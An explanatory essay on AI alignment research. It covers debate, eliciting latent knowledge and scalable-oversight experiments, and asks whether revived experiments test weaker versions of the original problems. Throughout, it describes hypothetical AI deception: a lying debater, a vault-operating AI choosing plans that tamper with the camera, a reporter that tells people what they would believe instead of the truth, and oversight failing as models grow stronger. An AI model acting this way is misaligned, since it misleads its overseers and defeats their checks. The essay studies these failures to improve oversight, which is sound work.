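# Do revived alignment proposals test weaker versions of the original problem?

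## What debate and latent-knowledge elicitation originally asked

AI alignment is the field of research that tries to make AI systems do what the people who build and use them intend. Researchers wrote some of its best-known proposals before any system could carry them out. They described ways to train machines that would reason better than their supervisors, argued about these ideas on paper and, at most, tried them on toy problems. Once language models could argue, answer questions and grade arguments, researchers revived several of the old proposals as experiments. To score the results, the designers of these experiments use questions whose answers they already know. A proposal for supervising machines that outthink everyone involved is hard to test this way, so the designers change the problem to make it testable.

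An experiment's fidelity is how much of the original problem's difficulty it keeps, and estimating it requires a fairly exact idea of the original problem. Most of the argument rests on two proposals. Debate, proposed in 2018, would train AI systems to argue against each other in a zero-sum game, with a less capable judge deciding who won. Eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), from 2021, is the problem of getting a model to report what it knows even when people cannot check what it reports.

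### The debate game

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) starts from what a human supervisor can do with a task. A person can demonstrate some tasks, such as picking up a block with a robot gripper, and a machine can learn them by imitation. Other tasks are too hard for a person to perform but easy to judge. Few people could steer a simulated robot's joints through a backflip, but anyone can see whether it did one. In still harder tasks, an answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the supervisor to notice. A second machine could point out the flaw, but its objection may also be wrong in a way the supervisor can't detect, and then someone has to point out that error. In debate, two machines continue this exchange of objections until a person can decide.

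The simplest version goes like this:

1. Two agents receive the same question.
2. Each commits to an answer. The answers may agree.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number.
4. A human judge reads the exchange and picks a winner, under an instruction such as to favour whoever said the most useful true thing.
5. One agent's win is the other's loss, and training pushes each agent to win more often.

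The last step makes debate a training proposal. The agents repeatedly play this game against copies of themselves, much as the Go program AlphaZero learned by self-play, and the judge's verdicts supply the reward. After training, a user can ask a question and take the answer from step 2 without a debate. The hope is that an agent whose bad answers kept losing will have learned to open with good ones. Irving and colleagues also allow for debates at this stage to strengthen an answer, but the scheme does not depend on them.

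The original debate proposal uses a person's verdicts on opposing arguments as the reward for training models. Her accuracy matters because the models also learn from her mistaken verdicts. An experiment that measures only whether reading the arguments helps her judge better than she would alone tests one part of the proposal.

Debate depends on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If the claim holds, they hope for three further things. First, at a Nash equilibrium, where neither agent can gain by changing its strategy alone, both agents would tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Second, gradient descent, the standard procedure for adjusting a neural network step by step, would find something close to that equilibrium. Third, the resulting agents would be about as strong as agents trained without safety measures,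 since otherwise developers would be tempted to skip the debate. The paper treats the central claim as an empirical question whose answer could differ between settings, and it proves none of this about people.

### Why a weak judge might be enough

The paper's example is a debate about where to go on vacation. Alice answers Alaska. Bob answers Bali, which is warmer, and the judge is inclined to agree with him. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that expedited service takes only two weeks. The judge may have felt sure at each stage and been wrong, first because she had forgotten about the passport and then because she did not know about the expedited service. The debate ends when one side has nothing left to say that would change her mind.

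The complete case for Alaska, Bali or anywhere else is an enormous tree of points and counterpoints, and a debate follows one path down it. An agent that switches paths loses. If Alice says "wait, no, Hawaii," she has conceded that Bali beat Alaska. When both players are strong enough to choose the most damaging branch every time, a single path is evidence about the whole tree. Similarly, a novice at Go who cannot evaluate a professional's opening move can learn about it by watching two professionals play the game out and counting the score.

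A counting problem shows how far this can go. Alice is asked how many prime numbers there are below 16 and claims seven, when the true answer is six. She has to split her claim in two, so she says there are four primes below 8 (true) and three from 8 to 15 (false, there are two). Bob picks the upper half. Alice splits again, claiming one prime from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob picks the second range, where the only prime is 13. Alice now claims one in 12 to 13 and one in 14 to 15. Bob picks the last pair, and Alice has to say that 15 is prime. The judge, who has so far only checked that the parts add up, divides 15 by 3, and Alice loses. If she had told the truth at the start, Bob would have had no winning reply.

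That took four splits for sixteen numbers. For 2¹⁰⁰ numbers, far too many for the judge to check one by one, it takes a hundred splits and one test of a single number. The judge can therefore settle a question she could not answer alone, without trusting either debater.

Irving and colleagues put this in the language of complexity theory, which sorts problems by the time and memory needed to solve them. Replace the human judge with an algorithm H that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. If H works alone, it can settle the problems in the class P. If one agent may hand it a candidate answer x to check, it reaches NP, the problems whose solutions are easy to verify once found. With two agents who alternate, H decides statements of the form

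∃x₀ ∀x₁ ∃x₂ … H(q, x₀, x₁, x₂, …)

or in words: Alice has an opening such that, whatever Bob replies, she has a further reply, and so on, until H rules for her. Every extra round adds a layer. If the number of rounds may grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play reaches PSPACE, the class of all problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is vastly larger than NP, though nobody has proved it.

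The result is striking, but its setting is far from a person reading an argument. The proof picks a judge to suit each problem. The judge has limited time but never errs, and the debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly. Irving and colleagues describe these as analogies and devote a long part of the paper to how they might fail. The judge may believe what she wants to hear, which makes it hard to refute a liar who opens with a falsehood she favours. She may have to rule on a step in a proof full of terms she doesn't know. Some questions require weighing many pieces of evidence together, and it is not obvious that such a judgment can be repeatedly split in half, as a count of primes can. Alice may be so much stronger than Bob that he cannot refute her lies, which is why the scheme calls for evenly matched agents. (Researchers later also worried about obfuscated arguments,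 whose flaw even the honest side cannot find.) The theory suggests that above some threshold of competence in the judge, only the debaters' ability limits what debate can do. Irving and colleagues leave it to experiment whether people are above that threshold.

### Handwritten digits in place of arguments

When OpenAI published *AI safety via debate* in 2018, no experiment could test that with language models because, according to the accompanying announcement, they were not good enough yet. The paper's one formal test therefore used MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, and each "statement" was a single pixel.

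The judge was a small image classifier that the researchers had trained to guess a digit from either four or six randomly chosen nonzero pixels. Two debaters, one honest and one lying, saw the whole image and took turns revealing one pixel each. They could choose which pixel to show but could not misreport it, and the judge saw only the pixels they revealed. The debaters chose each move with a tree search rather than a trained network. The search simulated 10,000 continuations per move and had full access to the judge, so the debaters played about as well as the search could manage against that classifier.

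| Pixels revealed | Judge with random pixels | Debate, liar may change its story | Debate, liar commits to one false digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The first column of percentages gives the judge's accuracy, and the other two give the share of images on which the honest debater won. For the last column, the researchers tried all nine false digits for each image and counted a win for the liar if any of them worked. Even by this strict standard, the honest debater did much better than random pixels. Much of the gain comes from making the liar commit to a digit in advance. This fits the theory, since a liar who hasn't committed can keep changing the claim to fit the revealed pixels.

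Irving and colleagues take an honest win as a sign that honesty is the best strategy on that image. By the same reasoning, lying was the best strategy on the other 11.1% of images in the six-pixel game. The successful lies clustered on claims that a digit was an 8 or a 9, probably because debaters could show only ink, and the natural way to disprove an 8 is to show a blank spot where an 8 would have a line. The average honest win rate of 88.9% is an encouraging first result, but training would reward agents for finding and using weaknesses like this one, so what they learned would depend on which lies succeed.

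The paper that proposed debate also introduced its first weakening, which matters for all the later work. The proposal concerns a capability gap, in which the debaters reason better than the judge. Existing systems in 2018 were mostly weaker than people, so Irving and colleagues used an information gap instead, and the paper says so openly. They showed the debaters an image and hid it from the judge, a digit classifier. Showing the classifier the image would largely remove its handicap, whereas a judge who faces a capability gap could have every relevant document and still not see which side was right.

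To try out debate, OpenAI researchers built a website where two people argued over whether a hidden photograph showed a cat or a dog, and each could reveal one pixel. They played it informally and found that the honest player usually won, but left proper trials to others. In its announcement, OpenAI wrote that the judges should eventually be humans, or models trained on human judgments, and that the agents should be powerful systems whose actions humans cannot directly follow. It described debate as a way to get a training signal for complex goals, with no guarantee that a system trained this way would stay reliable in unfamiliar conditions.

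### The diamond and the camera

Debate is meant to reveal the truth by giving a second system a reason to expose the first system's false claims. ELK starts with only one system, whose predictions depend on facts it does not report.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, written for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a vault that holds a diamond. Its sensors, locks and machinery are too complicated for the owner to operate, so an AI operates them. The AI's core is a predictor that takes in the camera footage so far and a proposed sequence of actions, and forecasts what the camera will show next. People rate the forecasts. The AI then searches through many possible action sequences and carries out the one whose forecast looks best.

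Some of those sequences are simple enough for people to follow, but others are too complex for anyone to understand. One of the complex ones might end with a thief leaving a convincing fake on the pedestal, or with someone tampering with the camera so that it keeps showing a diamond that is no longer there. The forecast looks perfect, so people rate it highly and the search selects it. This can happen even if the AI doesn't hate its owner, because the search selects for footage that people like, and tampering is one way to produce it.

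The predictor, though, correctly forecast that the camera would show a diamond after the theft. It could not do this reliably unless something in its computation represented the tampering. Christiano and colleagues say that a model "knows" a fact in the limited sense that some feature of its internal computation tracks the fact and improves its predictions. They do not claim to have a formal definition, and argue that they can do without one while the failures are as blatant as a missing diamond.

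More cameras would help for a while, but a sufficiently capable planner could presumably learn to get around those too. Christiano and colleagues want to avoid an arms race between owners and their own security system. They would rather get the information from the predictor, so they attach a reporter, a second output that uses the predictor's internal computation to answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the diamond is still in the room.

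The full problem statement requires a solution to produce a system that runs about as fast as the original, performs its original task about as well, and needs only a similar amount of computation to train. The requirement that gives the problem its name is that, for any question, the system must not give an answer that it unambiguously knows to be worse than another. When ARC offered prizes for proposals, it described the scope more loosely, as honest answers to "straightforward" questions whose right answer is clear and known to the model. This excludes deep questions of value and borderline cases. A reporter clearly fails, without any need for a theory of knowledge, if it says that the diamond is on the pedestal when the predictor's forecast depends on a thief having taken it.

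### Two reporters with the same score

The obvious way to train the reporter is to ask it about cases that people understand, grade its answers, and hope that it stays honest in cases they do not understand. Christiano and colleagues use two imaginary reporters to explain the problem with this method.

The direct translator translates what the predictor has inferred into human terms. For instance, if the predictor tracks what occupies each point in space, the translator scans those points for a diamond and reports its location. The human simulator uses only the actions and the forecast footage to predict what a person would conclude from them, and reports that conclusion. When a thief fools the camera, the translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the simulator reports that it is there because a person would think so.

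Let x be a case, meaning the footage together with the actions. Let t(x) be the answer according to the predictor's model of events, and h(x) the answer a person would give. The translator outputs t(x) and the simulator outputs h(x). People supply the training labels, so every label is h(x). If the trainers use only easy cases, where people are confident and correct, then t(x) = h(x) throughout the training set and both reporters have zero error. They differ only on cases where t(x) ≠ h(x), which are the cases where people would have given the wrong label.

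A few labelling errors make the problem worse by favouring the simulator over the translator. Suppose 20 of 10,000 labels are wrong because a person misread the footage. A perfect simulator reproduces all 20 mistakes and still scores 10,000, while the translator answers truthfully and scores 9,980. Even with no labelling errors, the score does not determine which reporter gradient descent will produce.

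People could label harder cases with help, and debate is one way to provide it. Christiano and colleagues consider using debate and similar schemes to train AI assistants that improve people's understanding. They assume for the sake of argument that these schemes work, and conclude that the ELK problem would remain. Assistance replaces h with a better-informed h′, so the two reporters disagree on fewer cases. But a predictor trained directly on data may learn things that no practical amount of explanation could convey to a person. They compare a future version of AlphaFold, the system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a model that could also explain why a protein folds as it does. The second might cost far more to train. On this view, debate expands the range of cases people can check, possibly by a lot, and ELK concerns the cases they still can't check.

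Since the labels cannot separate the two reporters, one natural idea is to prefer the simpler one. Translating the predictor's computation into an answer is surely sometimes simpler than simulating a whole person. But the complexity of simulating a person stays the same however large the predictor grows, while translation may become more complex as the model's concepts drift away from human ones. A truth probe, a small classifier that reads a model's internal activations and predicts whether a statement is true, in effect relies on translation being simple. Christiano and colleagues discuss the extreme case, in which a single neuron stands for the presence of the diamond. They grant that this would make the problem much easier, but note that somebody might find a neuron for "a human thinks there is a diamond" and mistake it for the right one. They expect the hard cases to be those where a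 familiar human concept corresponds to something very complicated inside the model.

### Average case and worst case

Tests of truth probes usually measure how often the probe is right over some collection of statements. This is an average-case standard, which a method meets if it works on most examples from some distribution. The original version of ELK sets a worst-case standard, which a method meets only if it works for every model and every situation that could plausibly arise.

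The difference between them is easy to underestimate when scores are high. Suppose a probe judges 100,000 statements with 99.9% accuracy, making 100 errors, and that 100 of the statements concern cases in which someone has tampered with the camera. If the errors fall at random, the probe will probably misjudge none or one of the tampering cases. If the errors are the tampering cases, it detects no tampering and doesn't protect the diamond, yet its score is the same. A perfect human simulator would produce this second pattern, because it would make only the mistakes people make when the camera fools them. A cruder probe that catches every case of tampering but raises 1,000 false alarms would score 99.0%, and the diamond's owner should prefer it to the simulator.

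Errors that are rare in a fixed collection can also become common among the plans a search selects. If the vault's planner considers a million action sequences, a probe with an error rate of 0.1% misjudges about a thousand of them. A planner that selects plans with reassuring probe readings will tend to choose one of the bad plans in that thousand.

Average performance is sometimes enough, and Paul Christiano, who worked on both proposals, has spelled out when. In *low stakes alignment* he calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, because they can gather data and retrain the system before the damage adds up. He gives the condition a formal version. Let ρ be the most that a single bad decision can cost, k the delay before the system learns from what happened, and T the number of decisions. The goal is a total shortfall, compared with an aligned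 system, of at most the order of

ρ · k · √T

The total shortfall still grows, but the shortfall per decision shrinks as 1/√T. It is on the order of 1% of ρk over 10,000 decisions and about 0.1% over a million. Such a bound might be acceptable for a spam filter, but it isn't for the vault, because a single decision can lose the diamond, in which case ρ is the entire value at stake.

Even when stakes are low, Christiano's argument that retraining will fix mistakes depends on having a good objective that penalizes them. This matters for ELK because a human simulator gets a perfect score in every round of retraining. Christiano acknowledges that even if every decision is small, things could go badly through many tiny changes that people do not understand.

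People have several reasons for insisting on the worst case and often confuse them. *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* tries to separate them. One is that a search, such as the vault's planner runs, can seek out the errors. Christiano and colleagues stress another, which concerns models rather than situations. A method that works on today's systems may fail soon after systems become smarter than their overseers, perhaps with little warning and too little time to invent a replacement. They therefore want a method that works however training shapes the model's internals, and a probe's flawless performance on one model is weak evidence that it meets this standard. The standard is very high, and Christiano himself put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at perhaps 50%. An experiment that falls short of it can still be useful, but a good score on an average-case test does not mean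 that the original problem is half solved.

### Six things an experiment can drop

Together, the two proposals describe a situation that no experiment could fully reproduce. These are the parts an experimenter can leave out.

1. *The size and source of the gap.* In both proposals the supervised system understands things that its supervisor does not, and the gap may grow without any obvious limit. An experiment can make the gap small, or make it out of hidden information, as the digit test did.

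2. *Training pressure.* Debate is supposed to shape its agents through the reward for winning, and the ELK reporter learns from human labels that may favour the wrong reporter. Asking an existing system to argue, or reading the activations of a model that nobody trained to satisfy a human evaluator, leaves that pressure out. The digit test is an odd case. Its tree search pushed hard toward winning, but nothing learned, so it could not tell anyone whether training finds honest play.

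3. *A human judge.* The 2018 proposal worries about belief bias, limited patience and unfamiliar concepts, and a model in the judge's chair may have different weaknesses from a person's. ELK needs a human too, because the human simulator is only dangerous to the extent that there are real human errors for it to copy.

4. *An opponent that conceals.* In debate this is a player who wins if the judge misses the flaw. In the vault it is a search that selects plans for looking good. Ordinary mistakes, which nobody and nothing has selected for being hard to spot, make an easier target. Here the digit test kept quite a lot of the original, although the experimenters appointed the liar instead of leaving the agents free to choose their side.

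5. *The worst-case standard.* Accuracy over a dataset is far easier to report than a claim about every plausible model and situation, and for the low-stakes uses that Christiano describes it may be all that anyone needs. For the vault it is not.

6. *Answers nobody can check.* This one is different, because an experimenter can hardly avoid dropping it. To score a debate or a probe, someone has to know the right answer. The usual way round is to withhold the answer from the judge while the experimenter keeps it, as the MNIST labels allowed. That gives a measurement, and leaves open how far success on questions with a hidden answer carries over to questions for which no person has one.

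## The case that weaker tests are progress

Most researchers who simplify these problems to fit an experiment say so openly, and some argue that it is the right way to work. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) criticize both kinds of earlier alignment research. Some of it, including the original debate paper, addressed the supervision of superhuman systems directly but was limited to theory and toy problems. The rest studied people supervising the models of the day, which did not yet pose the central difficulty. They wanted a setup that keeps some of that difficulty and still lets researchers "make iterative empirical progress today." On this view, researchers cannot realistically run a fully faithful experiment yet, so they should start with a less faithful one and improve it later.

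### Practising on a smaller gap

Ajeya Cotra, then at the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, made a detailed case for such work in 2021. Her example was getting medical advice from GPT-3, OpenAI's language model. GPT-3 had been trained on far more medical writing than any one doctor could read, along with a lot of nonsense, and by default it continued a prompt roughly as a random internet user might. It could plausibly have given better advice than it did. If people who knew less medicine than the model could reliably get that better advice from it, they would have solved a small version of the problem of supervising a system smarter than any human.

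Cotra's main reason was that engineers usually get good at something by building prototypes. She also thought that researchers who start early are more likely to meet serious problems while models are still too weak to cause a catastrophe. She questioned the worst-case standard because a method may work on the models we actually get even if no method works for every way training could shape a model. She conceded that her projects did not directly address a model that behaves well in training and then turns on its operators, and she was very uncertain how much they would help with that.

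She called her concrete proposal sandwiching. Researchers pick a task on which a model's ability lies between that of two groups of people. The less able group tries to get expert-quality work out of the model without help from the experts, who only grade the result at the end. For instance, people who can't program might try to train a coding model to the standard of software engineers. They can't check the model's answers themselves, but the engineers can grade them. The gap between the two groups comes from knowledge and skill, whereas the 2018 digit test created its gap by hiding an image.

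The talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* explains why success would be evidence about superhuman systems. If a form of oversight raises non-experts to expert level, it might raise experts above that level. This extrapolation is the weak point of the analogy. A layperson can become a doctor through ordinary teaching, whereas ELK's predictor may know things that nobody could teach a person. Sandwiching cannot test oversight across that kind of gap, because it needs human experts who already know what the non-experts don't.

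Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran a simplified version in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. Scalable oversight means supervision that stays reliable as models overtake their supervisors. Five people worked on each of two multiple-choice tasks, answering 100 questions with a 52-billion-parameter assistant they could chat with and another 100 without it. One task used MMLU, a collection of exam questions up to professional level. The other used QuALITY, a test of reading comprehension on stories of about 5,000 words, with five minutes per question so that nobody could read the whole story.

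| | MMLU | Timed QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes pooled | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Published estimates for experts | 90.0% | 93.5% |

Individuals using the assistant scored higher than they did unaided and higher than the model, and closed a little over half the gap to the expert estimates. They also picked up the kind of practical knowledge Cotra hoped for. They learned to trust the assistant on facts but not on arithmetic, and to restart the conversation and ask about each answer option separately, which exposed inconsistencies.

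More worryingly, about a fifth of the pooled answers were wrong on the 84 MMLU questions where the vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%. Bowman and colleagues saw participants accept plausible-sounding false claims because they knew too little to check them.

The experiment also left out much of sandwiching. Participants could talk to the model but not train it, and an answer key replaced the experts. Participants saw the correct answer after each question, so they never had to decide for themselves whether their method was reliable enough to use. Bowman and colleagues also excluded the best participant on each task, who had beaten the model without help (84% on MMLU, 89% on QuALITY). That kept the model's ability above the participants', but it introduced a selection effect in a group of ten. On QuALITY, the gap came from the time limit, since the same people could have answered if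 they had had time to read. Bowman and colleagues claim that researchers can use existing models to study how to oversee more capable systems, and the results support that. They don't claim that chatting with a model would be enough to oversee such systems.

### What a failed test rules out

A more cautious argument is that a method that fails on the small problem will probably fail on the large one. This requires much less resemblance between the two problems. Arcadia Alignment, a research group that published debate experiments in 2026, uses this argument to explain why it began with programming, formal proofs and visual puzzles, where it could check the answers: "if debate training can't deliver uplift here, it almost certainly won't on fuzzy ones." As a shortcut, the group samples many solutions and critiques from an existing model and selects those that do best with the judge, instead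 of training debaters. It similarly calls good results from this selection "necessary but not sufficient" for training to work.

Let H mean that a method works on the hard problem and E that it works on the easy one. The argument assumes that H implies E. If so, failure on the easy problem rules the method out for the hard one, while success only keeps it in play. How much a success should raise anyone's confidence depends on how many bad methods would also have passed. If p is the prior probability of H, and q the chance that a method which fails the hard problem passes the easy one, then

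P(H | pass) = p / (p + (1 − p)q)

Suppose a method has a 20% chance of solving the original problem, and any method that would solve it also passes the weaker test. If 90% of the methods that wouldn't solve it would pass too, a pass raises the chance to only about 22%. If 30% of them would pass, it rises to about 45%.

The extreme case is the human simulator in ELK. When it is tested on questions that people answer correctly, q is 1, so a pass leaves the probability at 20%. In a milder case, Burns and colleagues trained models on easy chess puzzles with correct solutions. The models did well on puzzles overall, but on the hardest ones they did no better than before training, and sometimes slightly worse.

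The claim that failure is decisive also has exceptions. If the judge already gets nearly everything right alone, for example, debate has little room to help, and a null result provides little evidence about it. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker model as judge in a Google DeepMind study, *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. They say that the model in a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues had largely mastered that experiment's easier mathematics dataset before training began, and suspect that this is why Wells and colleagues handicapped it by capping the length of its reasoning. Arcadia Alignment chose questions that its main debater usually got wrong or solved less than 60% of the time, but still suggests that they may have been too easy to show a benefit from a stronger critic.

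A test can also be easier in one respect and harder in another. Early experiments used easy questions but also weak debaters. Kenton and colleagues describe a study that found debate effective with strong human debaters but ineffective with GPT-4. The failure with GPT-4 doesn't rule out debate between better models, which is what the proposal was about. Arcadia Alignment turned off its debaters' private reasoning to save money. As a result, its critics would sometimes announce several supposed flaws and withdraw them before finding the real one, which gave the judge reason to distrust them. If debate had failed there, the lack of private reasoning would have been an obvious possible cause.

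So a low score counts against the original proposal only if the experimenter also shows that the test left room for the proposal to improve results, that the participants were competent, and that the cause of the failure would still be present in the hard case.

### Measuring the gap and listing the differences

Burns and colleagues offer a way to improve a weak test over time. They train a small model on correct answers, have it label new examples, and then train a much larger model on those labels, errors included. The small model stands in for human supervisors. They also train the large model on correct labels, to estimate the best it can do. Their measure, performance gap recovered (PGR), is the share of the distance between the weak supervisor and this ceiling that the student covers:

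PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

In one experiment with images the supervisor was AlexNet, an image classifier from 2012, which was right 56.6% of the time. The student reached 64.2% and its ceiling was 74.9%, so

PGR = (64.2 − 56.6) / (74.9 − 56.6) = 7.6 / 18.3 ≈ 41.5%

A smaller student reached 60.7% accuracy against a ceiling of 63.7%, which gave it a PGR of 57.8%. The less accurate classifier got the higher PGR, so PGR is hard to interpret without the underlying accuracies. Measuring the ceiling also requires correct labels, which nobody would have for the problem the experiment is meant to represent.

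The main experiments used models from the GPT-4 family whose training compute spanned seven orders of magnitude. Students beat their supervisors almost everywhere. On 22 language tasks, the largest students often recovered more than half of the gap. In chess, students with the smallest supervisors recovered almost none of it. Reward modelling, where the model predicts which of two replies people will prefer, is the closest of the three to how developers align models. It had the worst result, with students usually recovering about 10% of the gap.

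Burns and colleagues then added a training term that rewards the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradict the supervisor's labels. For the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the median PGR on language tasks rose from about 25% to nearly 80%. With small students, the same method did slightly worse than ordinary training. This complicates the necessary-condition argument, because anyone who had tried the method only on small gaps between supervisor and student might have dropped it.

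Burns and colleagues describe their setup as "removing one of the main disanalogies in prior work," and name two that remain. The first is that future models will probably be very good at predicting what people say, and so at copying human errors. The students in these experiments were poor at copying the errors of small models, and larger students copied them less. The experiments therefore test the human simulator problem in a setting where simulation is difficult, so the scores may be too optimistic. The second is that the students' pretraining text already contained human answers to similar questions. Superhuman knowledge may not appear in any text, and may be harder to elicit.

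"Weak-to-Strong Generalization" began to test both the pretraining problem and the imitation problem. In its image experiment, the students had been pretrained on pictures without class labels, and the larger one still recovered 41.5% of the performance gap. To study imitation, the paper used artificial supervisors, some with errors that a student could copy perfectly and others with random errors. Students generalized better when the errors were hard to copy, which is consistent with the worry about imitation, but the confidence term could help even when copying was easy.

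Later work raises further questions about the analogy. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) repeats the training with 12 pairs of open models on 15 tasks to test whether the similarity between supervisor and student predicts the gain. It attributes the gain to complementary knowledge, meaning that each model has information the other lacks. If that is right, the result depends on how the two models' knowledge overlaps, which may be a poor guide to the overlap between a person's knowledge and a superhuman system's. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error and concludes that the weak supervisor must be accurate and well calibrated, meaning that its confidence matches how often it is right. The owner of the vault fails this condition in the cases that matter, when the diamond is gone but the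 owner is sure that it is on its pedestal.

The same paper warns that too much training makes the student fit the supervisor's mistakes, which Burns and colleagues had already observed. On language tasks, using the correct answers to decide when to stop training would have raised their PGR by about 15 percentage points. They call this cheating and don't count it as a method, but it shows how an ordinary engineering decision can let answers that only the experimenter should have affect a result.

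### Doing without human labels

Collin Burns, that work's first author, had made a different argument in 2022, when he explained how his earlier research on truth probes might fit into a larger alignment plan. Human feedback works on current models because people can check their outputs, and it will presumably stop working when people can't. A method that never uses human labels doesn't depend on that ability. If it finds what a model represents as true on questions people can answer, that is some evidence that it would do the same on questions they can't.

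The method searches the model's activations for a feature that behaves consistently, so that it doesn't mark both a statement and its negation as true. The experimenter needs the answers only to score the result. This makes the test closer to the original problem, because the method can still work when the supervisor doesn't know the answers.

Burns said openly that he chose not to work on the worst case. He thought it useful and perhaps necessary to rely on convenient properties of neural networks, and he assumed that the model does not actively hide what it represents. He said his results did not show that future models would represent truth in a simple way when no person knows the answer. They also did not show that the method could distinguish a model's beliefs from its predictions of human beliefs, recover superhuman knowledge, or catch a deceptive model. He thought the field lacked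 good tests for the last two.

One plan for separating the model's beliefs from what a human would say assumes that only a few features behave like truth. Researchers could then find them all and ask questions that people can't answer. The feature for human opinion should give probabilities near 50%, while the feature for the model's own view should give probabilities closer to 0% or 100%. This might work, but it requires the model to connect what it knows to sentences, and a game-playing system can have superhuman concepts that it never links to language.

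One reply to Burns was that he gave too much credit to the absence of labels. If the model represents truth very simply, training on human labels would probably find that representation too, because reporting the truth would be simpler than any way of cheating. If the representation is complicated, consistency may not be enough to pick it out. Both approaches therefore depend on how simply the model represents truth, and experiments on questions that people can answer provide only indirect evidence about that. Anthropic has since built harder tests, comparing probes and prompting methods on data with a conspicuous feature other than truth, on unbalanced data and on impossible tasks. The case for weaker tests needs follow-ups like these, because each condition violates an assumption that a tidy dataset happens to satisfy.

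### Whether later studies put back what earlier ones dropped

If weaker tests are steps toward the original problem, later studies should restore some of what earlier ones left out. The table compares four studies on the features that have changed most.

| Study | Source of the gap | Pressure on the model | Supervisor | Opponent that conceals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bowman and colleagues, 2022 | Knowledge on MMLU, time on QuALITY | None, the model stays fixed | People | None, only ordinary mistakes |
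| Burns and colleagues, 2023 | Much less training compute | Training on weak labels | Small model | None |
| Arcadia Alignment, 2026 | Weaker judge | Selection among samples | Model | Selected for winning |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2026 | Weaker judge | Reinforcement learning | Model | Trained to win |

Tests of debate again include training pressure and an opponent with a reason to mislead, both of which are central to the proposal. Kenton and colleagues based the reward on the judge's verdicts, as Irving and colleagues intended, and used correct answers only to measure the outcome. This is much closer to the original proposal than having people chat with a fixed assistant.

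But the experiments no longer include a human supervisor. Training requires an enormous number of verdicts (Kenton and colleagues sampled their judge eight times for every attempt), and people are slow and expensive. Burns and colleagues list the absence of people as an advantage of their setup because it makes experiments faster. That is reasonable, but the studies with the most training pressure therefore provide the least evidence about human error.

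The capability gap is also modest. Kenton and colleagues' judge solved 66.7% of the held-out problems on its own, and the larger model solved about 77% after they trained it on correct answers. That difference of ten or eleven points is real, but it's a long way from a system whose reasoning nobody can follow. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026), which also tests a weaker judge on a stronger model's answers, cites a 2025 study by Engels and colleagues. In that study, every form of oversight they tried succeeded less often as the overseen system grew stronger, including debate, which did best at a given gap.

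None of the four studies meets a worst-case standard, and all use questions with known answers. Known answers may be unavoidable, but researchers could reduce their effect. Bowman and colleagues set the goal of techniques that work "on the first attempt," with no feedback from experts until the supervisors say they are finished. But their participants saw each answer as they went along. Burns and colleagues checked their methods against correct answers many times during development, although they held back their largest model and about half of the language tasks. A team could run a stricter test with existing models by withholding the answers until the supervisors had committed to a method and stated how much they trusted it.

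## The case that the subject has changed

A second view of the revivals is that the experiments may be good but test a different problem, because their questions leave out what made the original one hard. Withholding the answers would make an experiment stricter, but it wouldn't fix this. Some of the people who run the experiments partly agree. In the talk *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, Bowman describes his debate agenda as a "fork" of the older ideas. He hopes a person will use the model to fully understand why each answer is correct. In the more ambitious 2018 proposal, the judge would accept a conclusion after following one path through an argument far too large for her to read.

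### A hundred plausible steps

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes what happened when people played the debate game in front of human judges. Dishonest players found tricks, and the researchers changed the rules to stop them. When players dodged questions, for example, the researchers made both sides list explicit claims and argue about one at a time. They found no fix for what they called obfuscated arguments, in which both debaters know that the conclusion is wrong but neither can find the faulty step.

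Suppose Alice claims that an old dam will survive the next big flood. Bob has seen many similar dams fail and is rightly sure that this one will too. Alice supports her claim with 100 calculations about soil, concrete and water pressure, and her conclusion follows only if all of them are right. Just one contains an error, but an expert would need months to find it, and neither debater knows which calculation is wrong. The judge has time to examine only one calculation with their help.

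Bob can only pick a step at random, so he finds the error in one debate out of 100. In the other 99, the judge finds a sound calculation and rules for Alice, so training on these verdicts would teach Alice to argue this way.

Bob could tell the judge that every step looks fine but has a 1% chance of being wrong. This is accurate, but a liar could say it too. If Alice's claim were true and all 100 steps were correct, a dishonest Bob could insist that there was a mistake somewhere and that he couldn't say where. The judge would see almost the same debate. If she starts out thinking that the two situations are equally likely, one step that passes inspection raises her confidence in Alice from 50% to

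1 / (1 + 0.99) ≈ 50.3%

Even after checking 50 of the 100 steps, she still has an even chance of missing an error in a flawed argument. If she can check all 100, she doesn't need a debate, since Alice could write out the whole argument. She also can't rely on an estimate of how reliable a typical step is. If the steps fail independently, the conclusion has a 37% chance of being right when each step is 99% reliable, and a 90% chance when each is 99.9% reliable. She would have to tell these two levels of reliability apart in calculations she barely understands. Barnes and Christiano ran into this problem with honest arguments about physics, where the judge often had to be at least 99% confident in a single step to favour the right side.

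Their simplest example uses RSA-2048, a huge number. A fast test shows that it has factors, but nobody can find them. A dishonest debater picks some number X and claims that there is no factor below X and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but an opponent who could reliably identify the false one could also factor the number. Barnes and Christiano doubted that this particular trick would work, because the honest side could explain that checking the fast test is far easier than factoring. They worried more about ordinary physics problems. For every one they were studying, they could build a dishonest argument that they couldn't distinguish from an honest one.

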